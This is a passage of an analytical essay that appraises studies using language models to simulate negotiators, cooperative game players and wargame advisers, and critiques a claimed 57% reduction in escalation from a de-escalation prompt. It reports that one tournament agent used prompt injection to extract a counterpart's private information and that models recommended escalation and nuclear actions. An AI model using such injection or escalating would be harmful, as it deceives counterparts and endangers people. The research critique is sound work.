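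Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The average is about half, and the more capable models matched fewer. A match means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. For an action that half the teams choose, a comparison of 48 human teams with 80 simulated games has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The models could therefore differ substantially from the experts on some of the actions counted as matches.

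For a claim about an intervention, it matters more whether models respond to a change as people do. Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China sought to escalate. The experts' choices changed significantly only with China's behaviour, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training. The match between the experts and the two GPT-4 models is encouraging, but for accuracy and training it means only that neither group showed a detectable effect.

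The simulated discussions were much less realistic. Lamparth and colleagues describe them as having a "farcical harmony", and telling the models that all the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An intervention meant to help a divided team agree would have had no disagreement to resolve. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, yet adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because it gave the first two more weight.

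All three models are now several generations old, so the exact counts are mainly of historical interest. The comparison is also limited because the human experts were playing a game too and lost nothing by choosing badly, which newer models won't change. A model that matched them on all 21 actions would be a good imitation of experts in a wargame, who may not behave like a real security council.

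### The same average from different individuals

A simulation can reproduce how a group behaves while getting its members wrong. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models. The players, 625 on a regular grid and 604 on an uneven network, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In some sessions the neighbours stayed the same, and in others they changed every round. The table shows the average cooperation rate and, in percentage points, the standard deviation between individuals:

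| Condition | People: average | People: standard deviation | Agents: average | Agents: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. But the agents varied less than people in every condition and responded differently to their neighbours' previous moves. Randomizing their temperatures and giving them different personas didn't fix these differences. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the results more like people's in some respects, but the remaining agents still didn't follow the decision rules people used.

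Even the match in the averages is weaker evidence than it looks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine models on the grid and chose Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because it came closest to the human results. The other models produced very different levels of cooperation. A fairer test would use one set of human data to choose the model and another to evaluate it.

The missing variety also inflates effect sizes. If an intervention raised everyone's cooperation on the grid by 10 percentage points, Cohen's d would be about 0.6 with the spread found among people and 1.4 with the spread among agents. The most stubborn party can decide the outcome of a real negotiation, but a simulation with few stubborn agents can't show whether an intervention works on stubborn parties.

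Researchers have found a similar mismatch in bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models under identical conditions. Groups of people and groups of models gained about the same total from trading but used different strategies. A change in the rules might therefore affect people and models very differently.

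### People playing with a chatbot

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a preregistered laboratory experiment in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Three of the four groups played with GPT-5.2, and people in the fourth played with one another. Each player earned 30 points when both cooperated and 17 when both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. By the calculation in the first section, these payoffs give a purely selfish player a reason to cooperate if that chance is at least 35%.

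People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. With a human partner and a chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than with the AI. That difference was borderline significant and no longer detectable in the last three of the seven games.

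The two groups that chatted every round cooperated at similar rates but seemed to follow different strategies. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people with a human partner played tit-for-tat and 15% cooperated unconditionally, while none of those with the AI played tit-for-tat and 40% cooperated unconditionally. If GPT-5.2 had begun to exploit its partners, many of them might have kept cooperating. This is uncertain because an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically until the partner defects, and GPT-5.2 seldom defected first.

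Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection. This difference also matters to anyone who scores negotiations by their transcripts. A simulation in which agents always do what they announce would overestimate how well threats deter defection.

### Business students and models

*PieArena* comes closer to real bargaining because the parties have private information, can walk away, and exchange free-form messages over six rounds. Jiang and Akçakır took their human success rates from past studies, but *PieArena* collected 167 sessions with human participants at an American business school. In 23 of these, two students negotiated with each other, and in the other 144, a student negotiated with a model.

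The 23 student pairs negotiated a job offer in which both sides could gain by trading concessions. They averaged 0.874 on a scale of joint gains. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960 and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800, and both differences from the students were statistically significant. Copies of one model may have an advantage over two different people, since they reason in similar ways and can more easily infer each other's priorities.

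The researchers also tested an intervention, an added system that tracks what the other party seems to want and plans each round. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 0.903 but made no detectable difference to GPT-5, which had little room to improve. With this system, none of the models did significantly worse than the students. The result doesn't show whether a similar planning aid would help people.

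The models in the final comparison were also a selected group. The researchers started with 326 and removed, among others, those that couldn't reliably walk away when no deal would suit both sides. Removing them makes sense for ranking good negotiators, but a company using an untested model can't assume the model will walk away from a bad deal.

### A tournament of AI negotiators

Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in February 2025 in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. The agents then held over 180,000 negotiations. In the main round, they bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The scoring covered each agent's own gain, the joint gain, the impression the agent made on its counterpart and how efficiently it negotiated.

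According to Walsh, agents prompted to be warm and empathetic generally did better than cold ones. Many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win. Dominant agents sometimes got better terms when they reached a deal, but they also ended more negotiations without one. Warm agents still had to press for their own interests to do well. The overall winner reasoned through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers.

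This evidence for warmth is weaker than it looks from the number of negotiations. The entrants chose their own tone, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better instructions in other ways. Fewer than 300 people took part, so the comparison between warm and cold agents is based on a few hundred prompts, each used in many negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. A direct test would change only the tone of each prompt and use several models.

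Simulation results are directly relevant to automated bargaining because the real negotiators will also be language models. A company still has to check that the results hold for current models, its own contracts and the opponents it expects. In one comparison that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. A gain in a tournament of well-matched agents may therefore shrink when the other side has a better model.

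The results are better treated as a source of ideas for talks between people. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, sending text that got the other agent to reveal its private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as improper and refuse. Language models also filled in the questionnaire on the agents' impressions of each other, so a good score doesn't show that a person would have felt respected. Curhan warns that AI negotiators aren't "just digital versions of human negotiators".

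### Advice for real conflicts

Some people already ask language models for advice on real conflicts. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on negotiation and peacebuilding, evaluated such advice twice in 2025. IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) tested six models with questions based on conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two independent teams of five IFIT researchers rated each answer on ten criteria, such as whether the model asked about the context and warned of risks. Senior IFIT experts then reviewed the findings. The models averaged 27 out of 100, and the best, Google's Gemini, scored 37.8.

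The models did worst at asking questions. They averaged 0.18 out of 10 for checking the context and 0.06 for checking the user's goals. A human mediator would consider both essential. Most simulations can't reveal this weakness, because the prompt already gives each agent its goals and the facts of the dispute.

For their second evaluation in *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, Bussemaker and Freeman added a paragraph telling the models to follow basic practices of conflict resolution. According to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025), the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT improved from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3. If the same six models took part, the other four gained about 10 points each on average, so the overall average is a poor predictor of any one model's improvement.

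The added prompt drew on the same criteria that the raters used for scoring. Scores rose to 4.65 for checking context, to 2.82 for checking goals, and from 2.19 to 5.80 for discussing risks. These three criteria account for about 63% of the total gain. The result shows that models do more of what a prompt asks for, which is useful if the criteria describe good advice. To test whether the advice itself improved, IFIT could have had outside mediators rate the answers by their own standards, without knowing which ones came with the added prompt.

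The baseline is also flawed because the new scores come from two of the three original conflicts, while the old averages include all three. If the omitted conflict was the hardest, part of the gain came from leaving it out. If it was the easiest, the true gain was larger than reported. Comparing old and new answers for the same two conflicts would solve this.

A rating could go as low as −5 on each criterion, so IFIT's total runs from −50 to 100 and has no natural zero. ChatGPT's rise of 34.9 points is therefore better reported as 23% of the full range than as a 141% increase. Even with the prompt, IFIT still considers the models unreliable as a direct source of advice, and neither evaluation tracked what happened to anyone who used the advice.

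### The case for simulated subjects

Chupilkin makes a good case for using language models as experimental subjects. In real conflicts, the number of rivals, their history and their means of communication all vary at once. Experiments with people give researchers more control but are expensive, and they rarely show what participants were thinking. Some real negotiations are also closed to researchers. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* started from 330 real civil disputes, but the published records omit the mediation itself to protect the parties' privacy.

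Simulations avoid these obstacles. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models and changed one feature at a time. Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81.3%, while instead letting two agents exchange public messages lowered it to 42.5%. He argues that such experiments can test whether the mechanisms in a theory produce coherent behaviour, and can suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

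This argument can be checked against human evidence on the effect of communication. Messages between Chupilkin's agents reduced war by 22.5 percentage points. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, chatting with an AI raised people's cooperation by 35 points, and they cite an earlier study by Dvorak and Fehrler in which a chat between people raised it by 53. The direction is the same in all three studies, though the games differ too much to compare the sizes of the effects. But psychologists had already shown in the 1970s that discussion reduces defection, so a simulation that reproduces this finding adds little, and the models may have learned it from their training data. A stronger test would be whether later experiments with people confirmed a surprising prediction from a simulation.

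The claim about mechanisms is harder to defend. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' simulation, the decline in cooperation resembled the decline seen in people, even though the agents followed decision rules that people don't. A realistic outcome therefore doesn't show that a simulation has the right cause. An experiment can still show that a mechanism works in principle. If messages reduce war among agents with no emotions or shared culture, neither is necessary for the effect, at least among language models.

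How much money researchers save by screening ideas in simulations depends on how many useless ideas pass. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas for improving negotiation would work with people, and that a simulation gives a positive result for 8 of them. If it also gives a positive result for 36 of the 90 useless ideas, only 8 of the 44 that pass will work, or 18%. If it passes just 9 useless ideas, 8 out of 17 will work, or 47%. Both rates are better than the 10% expected from testing ideas at random, but the simulation would save far more money in the second case. Researchers can only find out how many useless ideas a simulation passes by testing the same interventions on people.

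The filter may also consistently reject certain kinds of good ideas. For example, an intervention that helps leaders win over their own supporters will fail in every simulation that doesn't include supporters. A negative result is therefore a reason to drop an idea only if the simulation includes the feature the idea is meant to act on.

### Closing the gap step by step

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone. The first is retrodiction, which means checking whether a simulation can reproduce known results. It should reproduce the effect of a change as well as the final outcome. For example, Dvorak and Fehrler found that people who could chat before every round cooperated more than those who chatted only once, while Anwar and Georgalos found almost no such difference with GPT-5.2. A simulation of human players should show the difference that Dvorak and Fehrler found.

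Famous peace talks are poor test cases, even with changed names, because the model's training data probably includes how they ended. Disputes that ended after that data was collected are better, as are unpublished experiments or a company's own closed cases. Researchers should use some of these cases to choose the model and prompt, and test the simulation on the rest. They should also check whether the simulation reproduces how much real negotiators vary and how they respond to one another, since it can match the averages and still get these wrong.

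If the simulation passes, the next step is a preregistered experiment with people, in which the researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They should include the gain the simulation predicts, so that they can't count just any improvement as a success. People and agents should play the same game, with and without the intervention, and the people should be able to lose money that matters to them. If the outcome is whether a pair reaches a deal, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take 385 pairs per condition, or 1,540 people in total. Recruiting that many people is expensive, which is the best argument for screening ideas in simulations first.

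Expert exercises come third because experts are scarce. Lamparth and colleagues' 214 participants formed only 48 teams. With 24 teams in each of two conditions, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. Such exercises are therefore better suited to finding out what the simulation lacks than to measuring a modest gain. Diplomats or mediators can point out that a proposed deal would never get past a parliament, or suggest a solution that wasn't on the list. Their refusal to use the intervention would also be an important finding. Researchers can then add the missing features and repeat the earlier tests.

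Field trials come last and should start with disputes where mistakes cost little and can be reversed, such as refunds. The parties should know they are taking part, and a person should be able to take over at any time. Researchers should assign whole disputes to the conditions at random, decide in advance when they would stop the trial, and check after several months whether the parties kept their agreements. For bargaining between AI agents, a company can skip the experiments with people and go straight from simulation to small real purchases with a strict spending limit.

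No one can run a randomised trial of ceasefires with enough cases to measure a modest gain. For armed conflicts, the strongest practical evidence will probably come from expert exercises and from mediators who use a model for limited tasks and make the decisions themselves. Freeman, who founded IFIT, points out that people in conflict areas already use these models for advice. Researchers could learn a lot by asking them what they did with the advice and what happened next.

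## A published claim appraised step by step

Elbaum and Panter's claim of a 57% reduction in escalation is useful to appraise because it comes with practical advice and a policy conclusion. US national security staff already use commercial language models, and earlier studies had found that such models often suggest escalatory actions. Elbaum and Panter wanted to know whether users could control this themselves, without retraining a model.

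### The experiment and its results

The study started from the eight-nation, 14-day wargame of Rivera and colleagues and ran it on Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. It used only the neutral scenario, which has no opening attack, with ten runs per treatment. Two treatments lowered the model's temperature. The other three changed the prompt: one gave the agents context documents, one had them think about planning, and one had them think about de-escalation.

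| Prompt | Temperature | Average escalation score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (baseline) | 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Standard | 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Standard | 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Context | 1.0 | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Planning | 1.0 | 4.61 | −28% |
| De-escalation | 1.0 | 2.76 | −57% |

The score is an average per nation per day. It drops from 6.37 to 2.76, or 3.61 points, which is a little less than the weight of one posturing action, such as a military exercise. A nation could lower its score that much by waiting instead of holding an exercise on nine days out of ten, or by making a trade agreement instead of holding an exercise on six days out of ten. The simulated world is calmer, but most readers would probably expect a bigger change from "57% less escalation".

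Scores also rose as the game went on. On the last day, the baseline averaged 11.1, while two of the treatments averaged 6.7 and 6.5. Both are about 40% below the baseline for that day but slightly above the baseline's average over the whole game. The treatments may have slowed escalation without stopping it, and a longer game would show whether they did. Scores from a single day are also noisier than the average over the whole game. In the original wargame, the 95% margin for GPT-4 was 3.3 points on the last day and 2.2 points for the 14-day average.

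### Did the content of the prompt matter?

The baseline is better than it first appears because the original wargame's standard prompt already instructs each agent to write private thoughts about its situation, in under 250 words, before choosing its actions. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes Elbaum and Panter's new wording as a request for "private thoughts about de-escalation strategies to reduce risk". Agents in both conditions therefore reflected before acting. The treatment mainly changed what they thought about, so reflection alone can't account for the whole 57%.

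The context prompt helps rule out the possibility that any added text calms the agents. It lowered the score by only 8%, so extra length probably doesn't account for much. But it is a poor placebo, because reading a document is a different task from writing down thoughts, and the content can also affect the agents. Depending on what the documents contain, they could make some nations more aggressive and others less so, and the 8% reduction might be the net effect.

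The planning prompt is a closer match because it also gave the agents something to think about. It lowered the score by 1.76 points, nearly half of the total reduction of 3.61. The remaining 1.85 points, a 40% reduction from the planning prompt's 4.61, can be attributed to the subject of de-escalation. This split is rough, because planning might itself lower the score in other ways, for example by drawing attention to what would happen after an attack.

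It is harder to say whether the de-escalation prompt simply asked for the result. The prompt stops just short of giving the agents an order. In the original wargame's list of actions, the description of formal peace negotiations says that they "can deescalate a conflict". The only other description that uses this verb is the one for international arbitration, and both actions score −2. A model that has just written a paragraph about de-escalation could pick them by matching words, without weighing risks. Researchers could test this by changing the word in the list to "ease tensions" and running the same prompt again.

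Chen and colleagues found something similar in the strategy game Civilization V. Models took over nations late in the game and could set how readily their forces may use nuclear weapons, from 0 (never) to 100 (whenever it makes tactical sense). In a pilot, asking the models to consider the ethical impact of their decisions had little effect, so the researchers added a sentence about the catastrophic harm nuclear weapons can do to civilians. The longer prompt lowered the setting by an average of 9.5 points. The general request seems to have worked only when paired with a fairly direct hint about the unwanted action.

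Asking for less escalation is a good method for a user who wants it, and Elbaum and Panter present their prompts as simple tools for users, so this isn't a serious objection to their practical advice. But their prompts should then be compared with the bluntest request, such as "avoid escalation", which none of the six conditions includes. If that request also produced a score of about 2.8, the agents wouldn't need to write about strategies.

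### The untested combination

Elbaum and Panter tested all three prompts at temperature 1.0, which had the highest score of the three temperatures. With the standard prompt, lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduced the score to 3.33, compared with 2.76 for the de-escalation prompt at 1.0. If the de-escalation prompt also produced 2.76 at 0.01, it would lower the score by only 17%, so someone who already runs the model at a low temperature shouldn't expect a further 57% reduction.

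The study did not combine its two best treatments, so the prompt's effect at a low temperature is unknown. The combined score would be about 1.4 if each treatment kept its relative effect, or about −0.3 if each kept its absolute effect. It could also be higher than 2.76 if the low temperature made the model repeat an aggressive opening move every day.

Chen and colleagues' results show why it is better to test how prompt changes combine than to guess. They tested every combination of three changes. The ethical prompt worked better when they also removed the written reasons for the previous turn's decisions, which had often come from another model, but not when they told the models that their actions had real-world impacts. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding that statement largely cancelled the ethical prompt's effect.

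Ten runs at temperature 0.01 may also contain less information than ten at 1.0, because they could be nearly identical. A narrow spread between them would show that the program is consistent, but not that the result would hold if the scenario changed slightly.

### How large the reduction might be

An interval for the 3.61-point reduction requires the standard deviation between runs in each condition, which anyone with the score of every run can calculate. The figures below instead use assumed values of 3 points for the baseline and 1 point for the de-escalation prompt.

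With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(3²/10 + 1²/10), or 1 point. For so few runs with unequal spreads, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side of the 3.61-point reduction, from about 1.4 to 5.8 points. The reduction could therefore be about 22% to 91% of the baseline score of 6.37.

This calculation treats 6.37 as the exact baseline. Fieller's method, which allows for chance in both averages, gives about 32% to 71% for the relative reduction. This range is narrower because a higher true baseline would increase both the reduction and the number it is divided by. With either range, "about half" describes the result better than "57%".

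The assumed standard deviations are guesses, but plausible ones. Rivera and colleagues' published margins imply standard deviations of very roughly 1 point for Llama-2-Chat, 2.6 for Claude 2.0, 3.5 for GPT-4 and 4.7 for GPT-3.5 in the neutral scenario. Different assumptions give quite different intervals:

| Assumed standard deviations (baseline, de-escalation prompt) | 95% interval for the reduction | As a share of 6.37 |
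|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.7 to 4.5 points | 42% to 71% |
| 3 and 1 | 1.4 to 5.8 points | 22% to 91% |
| 4 and 4 | −0.1 to 7.4 points | −2% to 116% |

A reduction of more than 100% is possible here because the score can be negative.

With the assumptions in the middle row, the p-value would be about 0.004, or 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction for the five treatments, so the prompt probably lowered the score. There is less evidence that thinking about de-escalation works better than thinking about planning. If the planning runs also had a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for that 1.85-point difference would run from about −0.4 to 4.1.

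### Nuclear actions

In the baseline, each nation took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per run, or about six in total across all nations over the ten runs. With the de-escalation prompt, the nations took none. This is probably the most interesting result in the study for a policymaker, but it is one of the least certain.

The average of 0.08 is the same however the six actions were spread across runs, but the strength of the evidence depends on that spread. If they happened in six different runs, chance would put all six runs in the baseline only about once in 185 times, which would be fairly strong evidence for the prompt. If they all happened in one run with a nuclear war, chance would put that run in the baseline half the time, and the difference would mean very little.

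Even without any comparison, zero nuclear actions in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% of runs. Few people would want an adviser that might recommend a nuclear strike in one crisis out of four. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a nuclear action.

Nuclear actions also contributed little to the 3.61-point reduction. At 60 points each, they added about 0.34 points to the baseline average, so even eliminating them would account for less than a tenth of the reduction. Most of the improvement came from milder actions, so the lower average isn't evidence that nuclear war became less likely.

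### What a lower score leaves out

The 57% figure depends on where zero is set on the scale. The designers subtract 4 points from every weight. Without that subtraction, and with three actions per nation per day, the same 3.61-point change would be a fall from 18.4 to 14.8, or 20%.

Part of the reduction could also come from agents that did less or gave unreadable replies. A small model can easily break the wargame's strict reply format, especially at a high temperature.

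Another problem is that some nations have aggressive goals. In Rivera and colleagues' design, the nation called Orange wants to expand to its historic borders by all available means, including military intervention, and agents have instructions to take their nation's objectives into account. If the de-escalation prompt leads Orange to open peace talks, the score improves, but Orange's agent may have stopped following its instructions.

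Elbaum and Panter accept that escalation is sometimes the right choice, and their stated aim is to align a model's recommendations with what its users need in a given context. That aim is sensible, but the escalation score can't measure it, because a blockade gets the same penalty whether or not it serves the nation's purposes. To show control in their sense, they would also have to show that a user can get a firm response when one is called for. The invasion scenario would be a good place to test whether an agent advising the invaded nation still recommends defending it when given the de-escalation prompt.

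The eight nations share one instruction template, so the prompt presumably reached all of them. The result doesn't show how a nation with the prompt would fare among seven without it, which is the situation a government would face if it could add the prompt only to its own system.

### Is a weak model a hard test?

Elbaum and Panter anticipate the objection that they used only one small model, Mistral-7B. They call their study a hard test because they chose a model they considered more likely to escalate and gave it only minimal treatments. They argue that if these treatments can reduce escalation in Mistral-7B, they should work even better on a more capable model.

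Mistral-7B's baseline score gives this argument little support. At 6.37, it would rank in the middle of Rivera and colleagues' results for the same scenario, above Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat but below GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The model also averages 0.64 nuclear actions per run, between Llama-2-Chat's 0.4 and GPT-3.5's 1.2. These comparisons across two studies are rough, but they don't suggest that the model is unusually aggressive.

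A high starting score wouldn't make the test hard, because it leaves more room for improvement. The test is hard only if the prompt is less likely to work on this model than on others. The result is impressive if Mistral-7B is bad at following instructions, but less so if its output is easily swayed by whatever subject the prompt mentions. Running the same prompt on a stronger model would help show which is true.

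Newer models don't all respond to prompts in the same way. Of the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.7 responded only to the removal of the earlier written reasons, not to the ethical prompt. The ethical prompt didn't even increase the use of ethical words in MiniMax-M2.7's reasoning.

### From the result to the policy

Elbaum and Panter are careful in most of the paper. They present their results as initial, warn that the treatments may work differently with other models and in other contexts, and recommend more runs. They also say their results don't show that language models are inherently escalatory or de-escalatory. Yet their abstract concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are "thus premature", which is a strong conclusion to draw from ten runs per condition.

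Rivera and colleagues asked for these models to be kept out of high-stakes military and diplomatic decisions until researchers know more about their behaviour and possible safeguards. Elbaum and Panter's experiment contributes to this research, but it would be a reason to stop waiting only if it showed that the safeguard works reliably. The conclusion would follow from one successful prompt if the case for restrictions were that models always escalate and nobody can do anything about it, but Rivera and colleagues' case was more modest.

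The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If a change of subject in the prompt can halve the score, some other wording can probably double it, and a vendor's change to the default temperature might too. According to a 2024 commentary from the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, developers could build a pacifist language model with existing methods, but its pacifism wouldn't hold for every input. A few words of gibberish or a suitably constructed scenario could make it escalate.

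Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on whether short prompts work reliably. They collected 130 moments from earlier Civilization games when a model sharply raised its readiness to use nuclear weapons or set it very high. They then replayed each decision three times with each of the 13 newer models under each of eight prompt combinations, for about 40,000 replays. Adding the ethical prompt and removing earlier reasons both lowered the average, but no single change or combination reliably prevented escalation.

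This isn't a replication of Elbaum and Panter's study. The prompts appealed to ethics rather than asking for strategies, and the outcome was permission to use nuclear weapons rather than their use. Every replay also began just before a point at which another model had escalated, though that is when a safeguard matters most. The added text made up less than 1% of about 50,000 tokens of information per turn, which may be closer to a real intelligence briefing than a short wargame prompt is. An instruction could have much less influence in a prompt that long than in a short one.

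Elbaum and Panter also argue that officials will use language models whatever researchers recommend, so advice on how to set them up is more useful than warnings. This is a good reason to study prompts, but it doesn't show that restrictions are premature. A rule that staff may use only tested prompts and settings would itself be a restriction, and Elbaum and Panter's results support such a rule better than no rule.

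Their second argument is that people will make the final decisions, so a wargame in which models act alone exaggerates the danger. That is probably true for now. Rivera and colleagues reply that officials overloaded with information and short of time may come to rely on a model's advice and approve it with little thought. Neither study included human decision-makers, so neither can settle this.

The source of the escalation is also unclear. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a handful of wargames between two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players found ways out of the crisis until the designers explicitly told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and then nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals matter more than the model's disposition, but they note that a few runs can't establish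 this. If they are right, the de-escalation prompt worked by counteracting the goals in the nations' descriptions, and it might fail when a user states a goal more forcefully.

### The claim the data support

At most, the results justify a claim like this: "In a neutral wargame with eight agents running on Mistral-7B at temperature 1.0, asking the agents to think about de-escalation strategies before acting lowered the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76 over ten runs per condition, but the true size of the reduction is uncertain." The results don't show that the effect extends to other models, real crises or nuclear risk, or that thinking about strategies works better than a plain request for restraint.

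The easiest improvement would be to publish the score of every existing run, with counts of each type of action. This would replace the assumed standard deviations with real ones and show whether the six nuclear actions came from one war or several.

The easiest new study to run would keep the same model and scenario and compare four prompts: the standard one, one asking the model to think about a neutral subject such as trade, a plain instruction to avoid escalation, and the de-escalation prompt. The main comparison, chosen in advance, would be between the de-escalation and neutral-subject prompts. If the true difference is 1.85 points, as it was with the planning prompt, and the standard deviation is 3, about 42 runs per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The 168 runs would require about 19,000 replies from a model that can run on a single desktop graphics card.

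Repeating the four prompts at a low temperature would double the number of runs to 336 and test the missing combination. League and Dawson propose a study of similar size, a few hundred runs on one fixed version of a model, to test whether assigned goals cause escalation. Researchers with the budget for both could add a version in which the nations have no goals, to see whether the prompt still makes a difference when no goals conflict with it.
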